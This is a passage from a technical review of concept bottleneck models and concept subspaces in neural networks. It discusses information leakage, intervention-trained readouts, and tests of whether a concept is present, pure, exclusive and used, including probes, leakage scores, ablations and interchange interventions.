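Havasi and colleagues found a sharper contrast. Their independent and hard models improved as they corrected more concepts, while their sequential and joint models quickly got worse and still made mistakes when every concept was correct. Koh and colleagues' sequential bird model had also improved with corrections, so sequential training does not always cause this failure. The inserted values may matter, since Havasi and colleagues describe setting probabilities to 0 or 1, which is more extreme than using percentiles.

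On the knee data, a linear readout benefited less from corrections than a three-layer one, even though the two were similarly accurate without them. Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Training with concepts set to their true values

A readout can learn to respond to corrections if it receives them during training. Espinosa Zarlenga does this by adding a third term to the joint loss:

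L_int = average task loss with every concept coordinate set to its true value.

All other activations still come from the encoder. The extra term needs only one more pass through the readout, which added about 10% to the training time of one model. In a model without free activations, L_int trains the readout the same way independent training does.

L_int is computed after the true values replace the encoder's values in the concept coordinates, so it cannot reward smuggling extra information through those coordinates. It trains the readout to use the true values and the free activations to supply the information those values leave out. The ordinary task loss still applies, so training still rewards smuggling to some extent.

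An earlier method replaces only some of the concepts at a time. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept two vectors, both computed from the input. One vector, z⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, z⁻, represents it as absent. If p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, the readout receives

z = p z⁺ + (1 − p) z⁻.

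In *random intervention*, training replaces p with the true label for a quarter of the concepts, chosen at random for each example. If one of these concepts is present, its mixture becomes just z⁺, so the task loss trains only that vector. A user's correction at test time also replaces p with the true label.

Espinosa Zarlenga describes random intervention as an approximation to L_int, but the approximation is loose. With 22 concepts, random intervention replaces five or six per example on average, and the chance of replacing all 22 is about one in 18 trillion, so the readout mostly learns to handle partial corrections.

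The method made concept embedding models much more responsive to corrections, but not plain bottleneck models or hybrid ones, which have extra free activations. The embedding models were also more robust to a few wrong corrections, probably because the vector for the wrong concept value still carries information about the target. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found, in a single run, about twice as much leakage in a concept embedding model as in a plain bottleneck model.

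### The argument that some leakage is benign

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is acceptable, and often necessary, when the labelled concepts do not determine the target. The argument divides each concept's representation into a part that a correction changes, C̄i, and a residual, Ri, that it leaves alone. The leakage is *benign* if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residuals together, R, contain everything in the input that is relevant to the target and missing from the labels.
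- **Localisation:** I(Y;C̄i|Ri,Ĉ₋i) ≈ I(Y;Ci|C₋i). Here Ĉ₋i stands for the representations of the other concepts and C₋i for their labels. This is the condition that the copied version of the toy network failed: the part that a correction changes should add as much about the target as the label does.

L_int promotes sufficiency. With the concepts set to their true values, the best possible readout has an average loss of

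H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The first term on the right does not depend on the network, so training can lower the loss only by increasing the second term, which is the quantity sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that a correction changes the concept's value but not the residual. It does not show that the readout will use the corrected value.

The toy network shows what can go wrong. Suppose the target is 1 if either c or n is 1. Coordinate z1 is reserved for c, and z2 is free. The table compares three things z2 could hold.

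| z2 holds | L_int, in bits | What z1 adds about the target, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.5 | 0 |
| n | 0 | 0.5 |
| The target itself | 0 | 0 |

L_int rules out the first version, but it cannot distinguish the other two. If z2 already holds the answer, the readout can ignore z1, and correcting c will have no effect. This version meets the condition of sufficiency but not that of localisation, which requires z1 to add 0.31 bits. (Strictly, 0.5 isn't 0.31 either. Learning c tells you more about the target once you know n, so "at least as much" would be a better condition than approximate equality.)

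Espinosa Zarlenga uses *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions first, to explain why training should favour the version with n. L_int supplies the true concept values in known coordinates, and reading them there is simpler than training the encoder to work out the concepts again and store them elsewhere. Once the readout relies on those coordinates, putting the concepts in them lowers the ordinary task loss, so training pushes the encoder to do so.

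This is a plausible hypothesis, but it compares using the supplied concept only with storing a second copy of it. A more serious alternative is that the free part holds the finished answer, as in an ordinary classifier. L_int favours the supplied concept over that answer only when the encoder makes mistakes. If the encoder has computed the answer from a wrong value of c, a readout that combines the true c with n will do better. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly makes few such mistakes, so L_int may favour the supplied concept most strongly early in training.

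### The experiments with 22 bird attributes

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the argument on birds, with labels for only 22 of the 112 attributes. The test used the two models compared earlier. The hybrid, with 500 free activations and L_int, got the species right 73.3% of the time, and the independent model, without free activations, 47.6%. The hybrid's mean AUC for the labelled attributes was 93.7%, and the independent model's was 93.9%. After several corrections, the hybrid was also more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 attributes corrected.

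Both readouts are linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare their weights. For each species, an average of 4.31 of the hybrid model's five largest weights matched those of the independent model. Two independent models trained from different random seeds matched on 4.45. Without L_int, the hybrid model matched the independent model on only 2.01.

In a further experiment without the concept loss, Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 neurons near the end of an ordinary classifier, assigned one to each attribute and trained the network with L_int. The neurons came to track their attributes with a mean AUC of 80.8%, where guessing would give 50%, and correcting them improved the classification. This supports the proposed mechanism, because the encoder could have learned which neuron belonged to which attribute only from how the readout used them. But the method still used all the concept labels, and the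 neurons tracked their attributes much less accurately than coordinates trained with a concept loss.

The results also held on other data, though one data set had only about 20 photographs per class. On that data set, Espinosa Zarlenga also tested randomly switching off 75% of the free activations during training, partly to make the readout rely more on the concepts. Simplicity bias may therefore not be enough on its own when the free activations can memorise the training examples.

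Havasi and colleagues offer independent support. They added up to 100 unlabelled yes-or-no variables to a hard model and trained it on some of the bird attributes. Once training included more than one or two groups of attributes, corrections worked about as well as in a model trained on all the attributes.

### Which objections the experiments answer

Critics such as Almudévar and colleagues object that interventions on an impure code are unpredictable, because changing the code also changes whatever else it contains. The experiments refute the strong claim that a leaky model can't benefit from corrections, but the problem remains when the extra information is stored in the coordinates that a correction overwrites. On animal photographs with labels for 9 of 85 attributes, jointly trained models with L_int but no free activations started out more accurate than independent ones, then lost accuracy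 as corrections removed the extra information.

The accuracy curves also show only the average benefit of correcting concepts to their true values. They don't show whether changing one concept has the right effect on the prediction for a particular bird, or whether an incorrect value would change the prediction as it should.

If the readout uses information outside the named concepts, a list of those concepts does not fully explain its answer. Margeloiu and colleagues compared each concept's influence in bird models with its influence in a readout trained on true concept values. The resemblance was modest for sequential models (R² = 0.47) and weak for joint ones (0.24). The overlap of 4.31 out of 5 is therefore an improvement, but it is an incomplete test. If five concept weights equal 1 and 500 free weights equal 0.05, the free weights total 25 and the concept weights only 5, yet the five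 largest weights all belong to concepts. Comparing the sizes of weights is also not very informative unless the activations they multiply are on a similar scale.

An independent model's concept values fully determine its answer, even when that answer is wrong and the model has too few concepts to explain why a bird belongs to its species. Espinosa Zarlenga's reply, that no model can fully explain its predictions when important concepts are missing, confuses these two kinds of explanation. In at least a quarter of the test photographs, the hybrid model identifies the bird correctly and the independent model does not. For these birds, the named concepts alone probably don't account for the hybrid's answer. The hybrid may still suit someone who mainly wants accuracy and a partial explanation, but it may not suit someone who has to audit every decision.

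*Foundations of Interpretable Models* accepts leakage about the task if designers control it well, but regards leakage between concepts as always undesirable. L_int does not penalise leakage between concepts or remove copies of a concept from the free activations. Any remaining copies matter to anyone who wants to delete the concept.

**Failure on unfamiliar data.** Corrections should be especially useful for unusual inputs that an expert can still interpret, such as a noisy x-ray. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding specks of noise to images. With every concept corrected, a plain bottleneck model was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because the corrections had replaced everything its readout received. Concept embedding models remained much less accurate on the noisy images, because their vectors still carried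 information from the input, which the noise had changed in ways the readout had not learned to handle.

The same paper proposes a partial remedy, MixCEM. It gives each concept value a fixed vector and adds an input-dependent one, scaled by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. A prediction of 0.5 removes the input-dependent part, and a prediction of 0.95 keeps 71% of it. MixCEM benefited much more from corrections on noisy images. With 5% of the pixels corrupted and no corrections, it identified 29.7% of birds, compared with 24.1% for a concept embedding model. Both scored about 74% on clean images. However, if the concept prediction for a noisy image is confident but wrong, most of the misleading information still gets through.

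The 2026 defence of leakage accepts that distribution shift is a legitimate concern. L_int uses images from the ordinary training data, so it does not train the readout to handle cases where the free activations become unreliable.

### Readouts added after training

A designer can also freeze a finished network and train a new classifier on the chosen subspace alone. The classifier is usually linear, but it has to suit the way the concept is encoded. A linear classifier would fail on the three "country" channels, because the label depends on distance from the centre of a sphere.

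Restricting the classifier to a few coordinates should reduce the number of labels it needs. A linear classifier on 512 coordinates can usually fit any labels for up to 513 examples, even random ones, so a perfect training score on 500 examples is not evidence that it has learned the concept. A classifier on one coordinate only has to learn a threshold. In ordinary linear regression with plenty of data, the extra error from estimating the weights is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of examples. Using 5 coordinates instead of 512 would therefore require about a hundredth as many labels for the same extra error, assuming those five fully contain the concept. If part of the concept is elsewhere, more labels will not recover it. Penalising large weights can also make the full classifier more competitive.

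Koh and colleagues derived a related result for linear models that learn both steps, from d inputs to k concepts and from the concepts to the target. With enough data, the extra error of an independent bottleneck model, divided by that of a model that predicts the target directly, is at most

(k/d · σY² + σC²) / (σY² + σC²),

where σY² and σC² are the amounts of noise in the target and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the target, the bound is 0.10. With equal noise it is 0.51. The advantage therefore depends on having clean concepts. In practice, a sequential model for knees needed about 25% of the data to match an ordinary network trained on all of it. On birds, the sequential model had no such advantage.

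*Post-hoc* bottleneck models allow a closer comparison of restricted and full readouts. They fit concept directions to a frozen network and train a readout on the resulting scores. A residual version also lets the readout use the rest of the representation. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* reports the accuracy of both on ordinary test images:

| Data | Concept scores only | With the rest of the representation |
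|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 attributes | 69.0% | 71.8% |
| Birds, a quarter of the attributes | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Animals, 85 attributes | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| Animals, a tenth of the attributes | 75.8% | 89.6% |

The restriction reduces performance only slightly when the concepts cover the task, but substantially when they do not. However, the bird scores predicted their own attributes poorly, with a mean AUC of about 63%, so the readout was probably identifying species from information in the scores other than the 112 concepts, even though it was limited to 112 directions.

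Surplus information can even help a new readout. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained concept embedding models on a quarter of the bird attributes, froze them and fitted simple linear classifiers for the remaining attributes. These classifiers were 94.3% accurate, compared with 91.8% for classifiers on a hybrid model. Their 2022 paper presents this as evidence that the embeddings are more interpretable, but it could equally reflect leakage between concepts or attributes that tend to occur together.

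A restricted readout should transfer better when a misleading property changes between data sets, provided the chosen subspace does not contain that property. Koh and colleagues tested something similar by pasting birds of each species onto their own type of background for training, then reassigning the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48.2 to 49.6%. Several species share each attribute, so the attributes were less closely tied to any one background. The networks were trained separately, however, so the result is only indirect evidence about readouts.

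None of these experiments compares, on new data, a classifier fitted to a reserved subspace with one fitted to the full representation of the same frozen network. Repeating that comparison with different numbers of labels would show at what point the restriction starts to help. A classifier restricted to the subspace would still be affected by the encoder's mistakes. On the reassigned backgrounds, the bottleneck models got about 7% of attributes wrong, roughly twice the error rate of similar models on the original photographs.

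## Testing whether the concept is where it was meant to be

A classifier that accurately predicts the concept from the chosen subspace establishes presence, but the other three conditions need separate tests. Researchers test purity by looking for other properties in the chosen subspace, exclusivity by looking for the concept in the complement, and use by changing activations and measuring the effect on the output.

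### Presence

To test whether a concept is present in the chosen subspace, researchers train a probe on that subspace and measure its accuracy on new inputs. Accuracy is hard to interpret alone, so Naowarat and colleagues place it on a scale from the accuracy of always guessing the most common label to that of a probe on the whole representation. If 90% of texts mention no country, a probe with 91% accuracy is only one percentage point better than guessing "no country" every time. Researchers can also compare the result with probes on random subspaces of the same size. In HuBERT, a speech model, probes could identify speech sounds fairly well even from random directions, so a good score on a chosen subspace would not show that the subspace is special.

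A probe can also score well by memorising. If it reads the vectors of single words, and the same words appear in the training and test data, it could learn separate answers for "France", "Peru" and "spoon" without finding anything that countries have in common. Hewitt and Liang introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A *control task* gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A second probe of the same kind learns these labels, and the first probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy minus the second one's. A probe that scores 97% on real labels and 92% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so memorisation could account for much of its accuracy. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy.

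However, low selectivity is hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, only 20 points below its score on real ones, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The representation may have kept each word's identity, which is enough to predict any label that is fixed for each word.

A control works best when it tests a specific alternative explanation for a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average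 AUC margin of 0.26 to 0.28. A designer who suspects that a "country" probe is detecting long texts could likewise shuffle labels among texts of similar length.

A threshold on one reserved coordinate can memorise very little. Control tasks matter more for large subspaces, and especially for probes on the complement.

### Purity and the leakage scores

Each purity probe tests for only one other property. Naowarat and colleagues measure purity as the error rate of a probe that predicts a second concept from the first concept's subspace. This measure makes small subspaces look pure. BERT's gender subspace, for example, had one dimension, and a linear probe can hardly separate 28 professions along a line. The larger profession subspace did contain gender.

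Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, combined many such probes into the *oracle impurity score*. For every pair of concepts, a small nonlinear network predicts concept j from the code for concept i, which gives an AUC, Aij. Another predicts concept j from the true label of concept i, which gives Bij. With k concepts, the score is

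(2/k) √(Σij (Aij − Bij)²).

Suppose that n in the impure toy network also has a label and that z2 is its coordinate. The true label c predicts n with an AUC of 0.5, but z1 = c + 0.1n predicts it with an AUC of 1. The AUCs match for the other three pairs, so the score is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the differences are squared, missing information raises the score just as surplus information does. For the 112 bird attributes, the score also requires 12,432 classifiers for the pairs of different concepts alone, and randomness in their training makes the score noisy.

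Parisini and colleagues replaced these classifiers with direct estimates of mutual information. Their score for task leakage is

max(0, [I(Zi;Y) − I(Ci;Y)] / H(Y)),

and their score for leakage between two concepts is

max(0, I(Zi;Zj)/√(H(Zi)H(Zj)) − I(Ci;Cj)/√(H(Ci)H(Cj))).

If the toy target is 1 when either c or n is 1, the impure coordinate has a task score of 0.5/0.81 = 0.62. With z2 again reserved for n, the score between the two concepts is 1/√2 = 0.71. The second score compares the codes with each other, so we can't tell from it which one contains the surplus.

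Parisini and colleagues compared the scores with the accuracy that models lost when true concepts replaced predicted ones. The task score had a statistically significant correlation with this loss on all eight data sets, the score between concepts on five, and the oracle impurity score on three. This comparison favours scores that detect surplus information the readout uses. A large loss is good evidence of leakage, but a small one does not rule it out.

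Makonnen and colleagues estimate I(Y;Z|C) with two classifiers. The first predicts the target from the true concept labels, and the second from the labels and the codes. The estimate is the first classifier's loss minus the second's. In synthetic data with known amounts of leakage, the estimate generally rose and fell with the true amount, but it was sometimes negative, even though mutual information cannot be. This can happen because each classifier's loss is somewhat above the best possible one, and the two errors need not cancel. For example, if the codes add 0.10 bits but the first classifier's loss is 0.02 bits too high and the second's is 0.20 bits too high, the estimate is −0.08 bits. Decision-tree ensembles built with XGBoost gave the most reliable results.

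*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) presents a score that is easier to compute. It takes the concepts least correlated with the target and compares how well a linear classifier predicts the target from their true values and from their predicted values. If the predicted values give better predictions, they must contain extra information about the target, though a linear classifier may fail to detect such information.

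A low leakage score can also mean that the model does not use its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, one architecture scored almost zero because it predicted the target directly from the image.

### Exclusivity

If a probe trained on the complement of the chosen subspace predicts the concept more accurately than correlated properties allow, the concept is not confined to that subspace. A probe that fails is only weak evidence that the concept is absent from the complement, especially if the probe is linear, so a careful test includes nonlinear probes of several sizes.

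The test also needs enough data. On 200 balanced test texts, guessing scores between 43 and 57% about 95% of the time, and detecting an advantage of one percentage point takes around 10,000 texts. Planting a faint or nonlinear copy of the concept in the complement tests whether the probes can detect it. If they can, failing to find anything else there is more informative.

For models with many labelled concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the *niche impurity score*. It is calculated by removing the coordinates whose correlation with a concept exceeds a threshold, measuring the AUC with which the remaining coordinates predict that concept, and averaging over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 should mean that the remaining coordinates contain no information about the concept. But if a concept's own coordinate has a correlation of 0.8 with its label, that coordinate is not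 removed at thresholds above 0.8, which can raise the score to 0.6 even if no other coordinate predicts the concept. The score also does not account for related concepts, which may be why Parisini and colleagues found it very high even in models that they consider free of leakage.

### Use

Researchers test whether a network uses the information in the chosen subspace through ablations, replacements and swaps like those applied to the "country" networks. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) defines *interchange accuracy* as the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's.

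This measure needs a baseline too. If 10% of texts mention a country, two random texts have the same label 82% of the time, and swapping between them should not change the "country" output. An otherwise accurate network that doesn't use the chosen subspace therefore has an interchange accuracy of 82%. Counting only pairs with different labels lowers that network's accuracy to zero.

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that interchange accuracy depends only on final answers. Two causal models that predict the same answers after every swap therefore get the same score, even if their intermediate steps are very different.

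Specificity requires a separate measurement. In an example from Muratore and Mathis, overwriting an entity's continent should change the model's answer to a question about its continent, but not to one about its language. They also measure the total probability the model gives to the permitted answers. If an edit sharply lowers that total, it has probably damaged the model as well as changing the concept.

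Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples demonstrated a relation, then corrupted the prompts. Copying activations in a subspace of about 70 dimensions, out of 4,096, from the intact run into the corrupted run restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Copying the complement, which covers the remaining dimensions, restored none of it. Random subspaces of the same size as the first had little effect, so the size of the edit does not explain the result. The complement might still contain a copy of the relation that the model does not use.

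### The tests applied to the toy network

The table shows the results of these tests on the four versions of the toy network, whose target is c. Swaps use only pairs of inputs with different values of c.

| Test | Clean | Impure | Copied | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for c on z1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flexible probe for n on z1 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Task leakage score for z1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
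| Probe for c on z2 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy after setting z1 to 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Correct outputs after swapping z1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Outputs changed by swapping z2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Separating all four versions requires three tests: the probe for n on z1, the probe for c on z2, and one of the interventions. The leakage score does not detect the impure version because n does not affect this target.

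### Edits that mislead

An intervention is informative only if the readout responds to the edited vector roughly as it would to a real one. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply activations by up to 15. Even zero can be unnatural: if the codes for "present" and "absent" centre on 3 and −3, with noise of size 1, the readout has rarely received anything near zero, and its response there may be arbitrary. In the toy network, zero is the ordinary code for "absent", so the ablation replaces the concept's value without removing the concept itself. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats setting activations to zero and setting them to their average as different doses of the same intervention, and cites evidence that the choice changes which components seem to matter.

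Taking the replacement values from another real input keeps the chosen coordinates within their normal range, but their combination with the rest of the representation may still be unusual. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) uses cases with known correct verdicts to test methods for detecting harmful edits.

An edit can also work through a pathway that the network never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with three neurons, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and an output of 2h2 + h3. Because h2 is zero on real inputs, the output normally depends only on h3. Suppose the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 5, and we replace the base's component along the direction halfway between the h1 and h2 axes with the source's. The base vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. This matches the source's output,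 but only because the edit activates h2.

Swapping h1 and h2 completely would leave h2 at zero and the output at 1, so a larger swap can expose the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports this comparison for a language model, where a misleading direction in one feed-forward layer reduced the preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer gave −8% on the same scale. The comparison gives only a warning sign, because a direction that the 2023 paper presents as genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything. Choosing coordinates in advance prevents a search from finding a misleading direction, but training on swaps could still create a similar route by changing the weights.

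### Backup copies

Ablation can miss a subspace that the network uses. Suppose z1 and z2 both contain c and the output is the larger of the two. Setting either to zero leaves every answer right, and only removing both destroys the information. Swapping z1 between inputs with different values of c gives the right answer half the time, which shows that z1 has some effect.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation in language models recalling facts. Later layers partly made up for the removal of an earlier one, even though layers are never removed in normal use. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect in several models, but it was imperfect and noisy.

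Normalisation can partly offset the ablation of a concept from the chosen subspace, because rescaling the vector strengthens any copy of the concept left in the complement. If the copy in the subspace contributes 3 to a vector and the copy in the complement contributes 4 at right angles to it, the vector has length 5, and normalisation turns the contributions into 0.6 and 0.8. Ablating the first copy raises the second from 0.8 to 1, an increase of 25%. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the chosen subspace. If probes have found a copy in the complement, ablating both copies is more informative.

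### Correlated labels and tests used in training

Suppose again that concept C and property D agree on 90% of inputs, and that the reserved coordinate has learned D. A probe for C on that coordinate then scores 90% on ordinary test data. The probe is wrong whenever C and D disagree, so it scores 50% on a test set where they agree on half the inputs.

Correlation can also make a sound network look faulty. If the complement contains D, as it should, a probe will predict C from it with 90% accuracy, so the baseline should be a classifier that receives D. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) used such a baseline when probing for whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Always guessing the more common form was 67% accurate, a classifier that saw only the last word before the verb was 85% accurate, and the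 probe was 93% accurate. Only the 8-point gap between the probe and the classifier suggests that the model represented more than that word.

The impurity scores can miss this kind of fault because they use unaltered inputs. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found models that had acceptable values on both scores even though their concept predictors relied on the wrong part of the input. The paper detected the problem by altering the input and checking which concept predictions changed.

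A test is also weaker if the network was trained to pass it, as the "country" networks were with the replacement test. New inputs help only partly, because the network may have learned to pass that particular kind of test, so a different kind is better.

Even a mathematical guarantee, such as LEACE's, may hold only for the data used to fit the method. When Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE on one set of speech recordings, trained the probe on a second and tested it on a third, they could still recover a substantial amount of the information LEACE was meant to remove.

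### Relearning after deletion

Another test is to delete the chosen subspace, retrain the network on examples of the concept and count the steps until it recovers the concept. The result depends on which weights can change. If only the readout can change, retraining amounts to training a probe on the complement, so the copied toy network recovers quickly and the clean version never does. If the encoder can change too, the clean version also recovers, because the encoder can learn to compute c from the input again and put it in z2.

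Fast relearning might mean that a complete copy of the concept survived. It might also mean that the encoder's earlier layers still compute the concept on the way to the deleted coordinates, or that the network can get most answers right from a correlated property. The concept might also be easy to learn from scratch. A baseline for this is how fast the concept is learned by a network that never learned it before but is equally good at everything else, like the early-stopped filtered models in the tests by Shilov and colleagues.

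If the edited network relearns much faster than this baseline, it has kept something useful. Probing the complement before retraining can help identify what it kept and where, which can't be determined from the relearning speed. Slow relearning is only moderate evidence that the concept is gone, because other examples, a different learning rate or a different choice of weights might bring it back sooner.

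### Searching without knowledge of the design

Distributed alignment search offers an independent check on the chosen location. The researcher freezes the trained network and searches for a subspace as if nobody had reserved one:

1. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions, k, and start with k random perpendicular directions of length 1. These form the columns of a matrix W.
2. Swap only the part of the activations along those directions between a base and a source, which is an interchange intervention with P = WWᵀ.
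3. Compare the output with the one that the causal model requires.
4. Rotate the directions to reduce the error, and repeat with new pairs.
5. Measure interchange accuracy on pairs that the search has not used.

The researcher can then compare the result with the chosen subspace. A natural measure of overlap is the average squared length of the columns of W after projection onto that subspace. It is 1 if the columns all lie in the subspace and 0 if they are all perpendicular to it. If the chosen subspace consists of three channels out of 64, a random subspace overlaps with it by about 0.05 on average, so an overlap of 0.9 would be strong evidence that the search had found the designed location.

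Low overlap is harder to interpret. In the bypassed toy network, the search can find z2, and the low overlap with z1 correctly indicates that the design failed. In the copied version, z1 and the diagonal between z1 and z2 both give perfect swaps, because the two coordinates always change together. The search can therefore find the diagonal, which overlaps with z1 by only 0.5, even though z1 works just as well.

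A search that rewards large effects can also choose a direction whose effect is larger than that of swapping the whole vector. In the copied version, when c changes by 1, swapping along a direction 22.5° from z1 changes the output by 1.21, while swapping the whole vector changes it by exactly 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* describes this kind of inflation in learned subspaces. The whole-vector swap is therefore a useful comparison here as well.

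Interchange accuracy also tolerates some error in the direction. If the clean version rounds its output to 0 or 1, every direction less than 22.5° from z1 gives perfect swaps. A modest angle between the learned and chosen subspaces is therefore not a concern.

Running the search again in the complement alone would test for another route to the output. It would find one in the bypassed version but not in the copied version, where the output never uses z2. The search can supplement nonlinear probes but cannot replace them. It should also cover layers other than the designed one, which can take a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues reduce the computation by first matching the effects of swaps at many locations with the causal model's predictions. On a multiple-choice task, this made the search about 20 times faster with similar accuracy.

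### Studies of concept subspaces from 2026

The framework of Naowarat and colleagues measures presence (which they call retention), exclusivity (measured as leakage), purity and *interference*, the damage that removing one concept's subspace does to another concept. It does not measure use. In HuBERT, the best methods found subspaces that contained most of the information about speech sounds and left little outside, but no method did this for speakers when the test used new voices.

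A 40-dimensional subspace fitted to 40 speakers worked almost perfectly for those speakers but much less well for 40 others. Fitting it to 1,172 speakers helped only slightly. Enlarging it to as many as 700 dimensions captured more about new speakers but also more about speech sounds, so purity fell. A designer who reserves a few coordinates for "country" could likewise find that they work less well for countries missing from the training labels, and should test on those countries as well as on new texts.

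In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) studied six concepts with many possible values, such as animals, countries and days of the week. They used ten methods to find a subspace for each concept in four language models, then sampled random points from that subspace and mixed them into the model's activations as it answered unrelated prompts. Another model judged whether each answer mentioned the concept, read well and followed the prompt. A separate score measured the variety of examples, since a subspace for animals should yield more than cats and dogs.

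On the smallest model, subspaces centred on the average activation for the concept scored 1.54 to 1.59 out of 2, compared with 0.68 and 1.04 for two single-direction methods. Much of this came from the choice of centre, since random points around the same average, with no learned directions, scored 1.39. Those random points did much worse in the other three models. Subspaces through the origin generally did worse than those with the right centre, so a designer who samples from or resets a reserved subspace should check where its normal values lie. No method consistently beat asking the model to include the concept.

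MAxBench's "exclusivity" is close to purity, but the benchmark tests it loosely, because a text about animals can receive the full score for the concept even if the edit also introduced something else. The benchmark does not test whether the complement contains the concept. Like the steering tests on Steerling-8B, it does not show how the model behaves without steering.

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues asked whether the training loss acts on the subspace from which a probe reads a concept. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and measured what share of its squared length fell within that subspace. A random subspace with 15 of 1,000 dimensions would contain 1.5% on average. The score counts doublings above that average, so if the probe's subspace contains 6%, or four times as much, the score is 2. Subtracting the same score for a control task gives the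 *Concept Energy*.

Wang and colleagues tracked 12 properties, including parts of speech and types of named entity, at 19 points in the training of two models. From step 64 onwards, Concept Energy was positive in 87 to 90% of measurements, so the loss was usually more sensitive along the properties' subspaces than along the controls. Concept Energy first peaked before the steepest rise in probe selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in one model and 9 in the other. However, the point at which half the total energy had accumulated came before that rise for only 4 properties in each model, so the order depends on which point is used.

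Behaviour could lag well behind both measures. For subject-verb agreement, selectivity rose fastest around step 297 and Concept Energy first peaked around step 357, but the model's choice of grammatical sentences improved fastest only around step 1,414. A probe applied between the last two points would have found the information before most of the improvement in behaviour.

Wang and colleagues warn against treating Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept. Suppose that z1 contains c + 0.1n and the readout extracts only n. The loss is then sensitive to z1, and a probe reads c from z1 perfectly, but the output does not depend on c. Swapping z1 between inputs that differ in c but share n would reveal this, because the output would not change.
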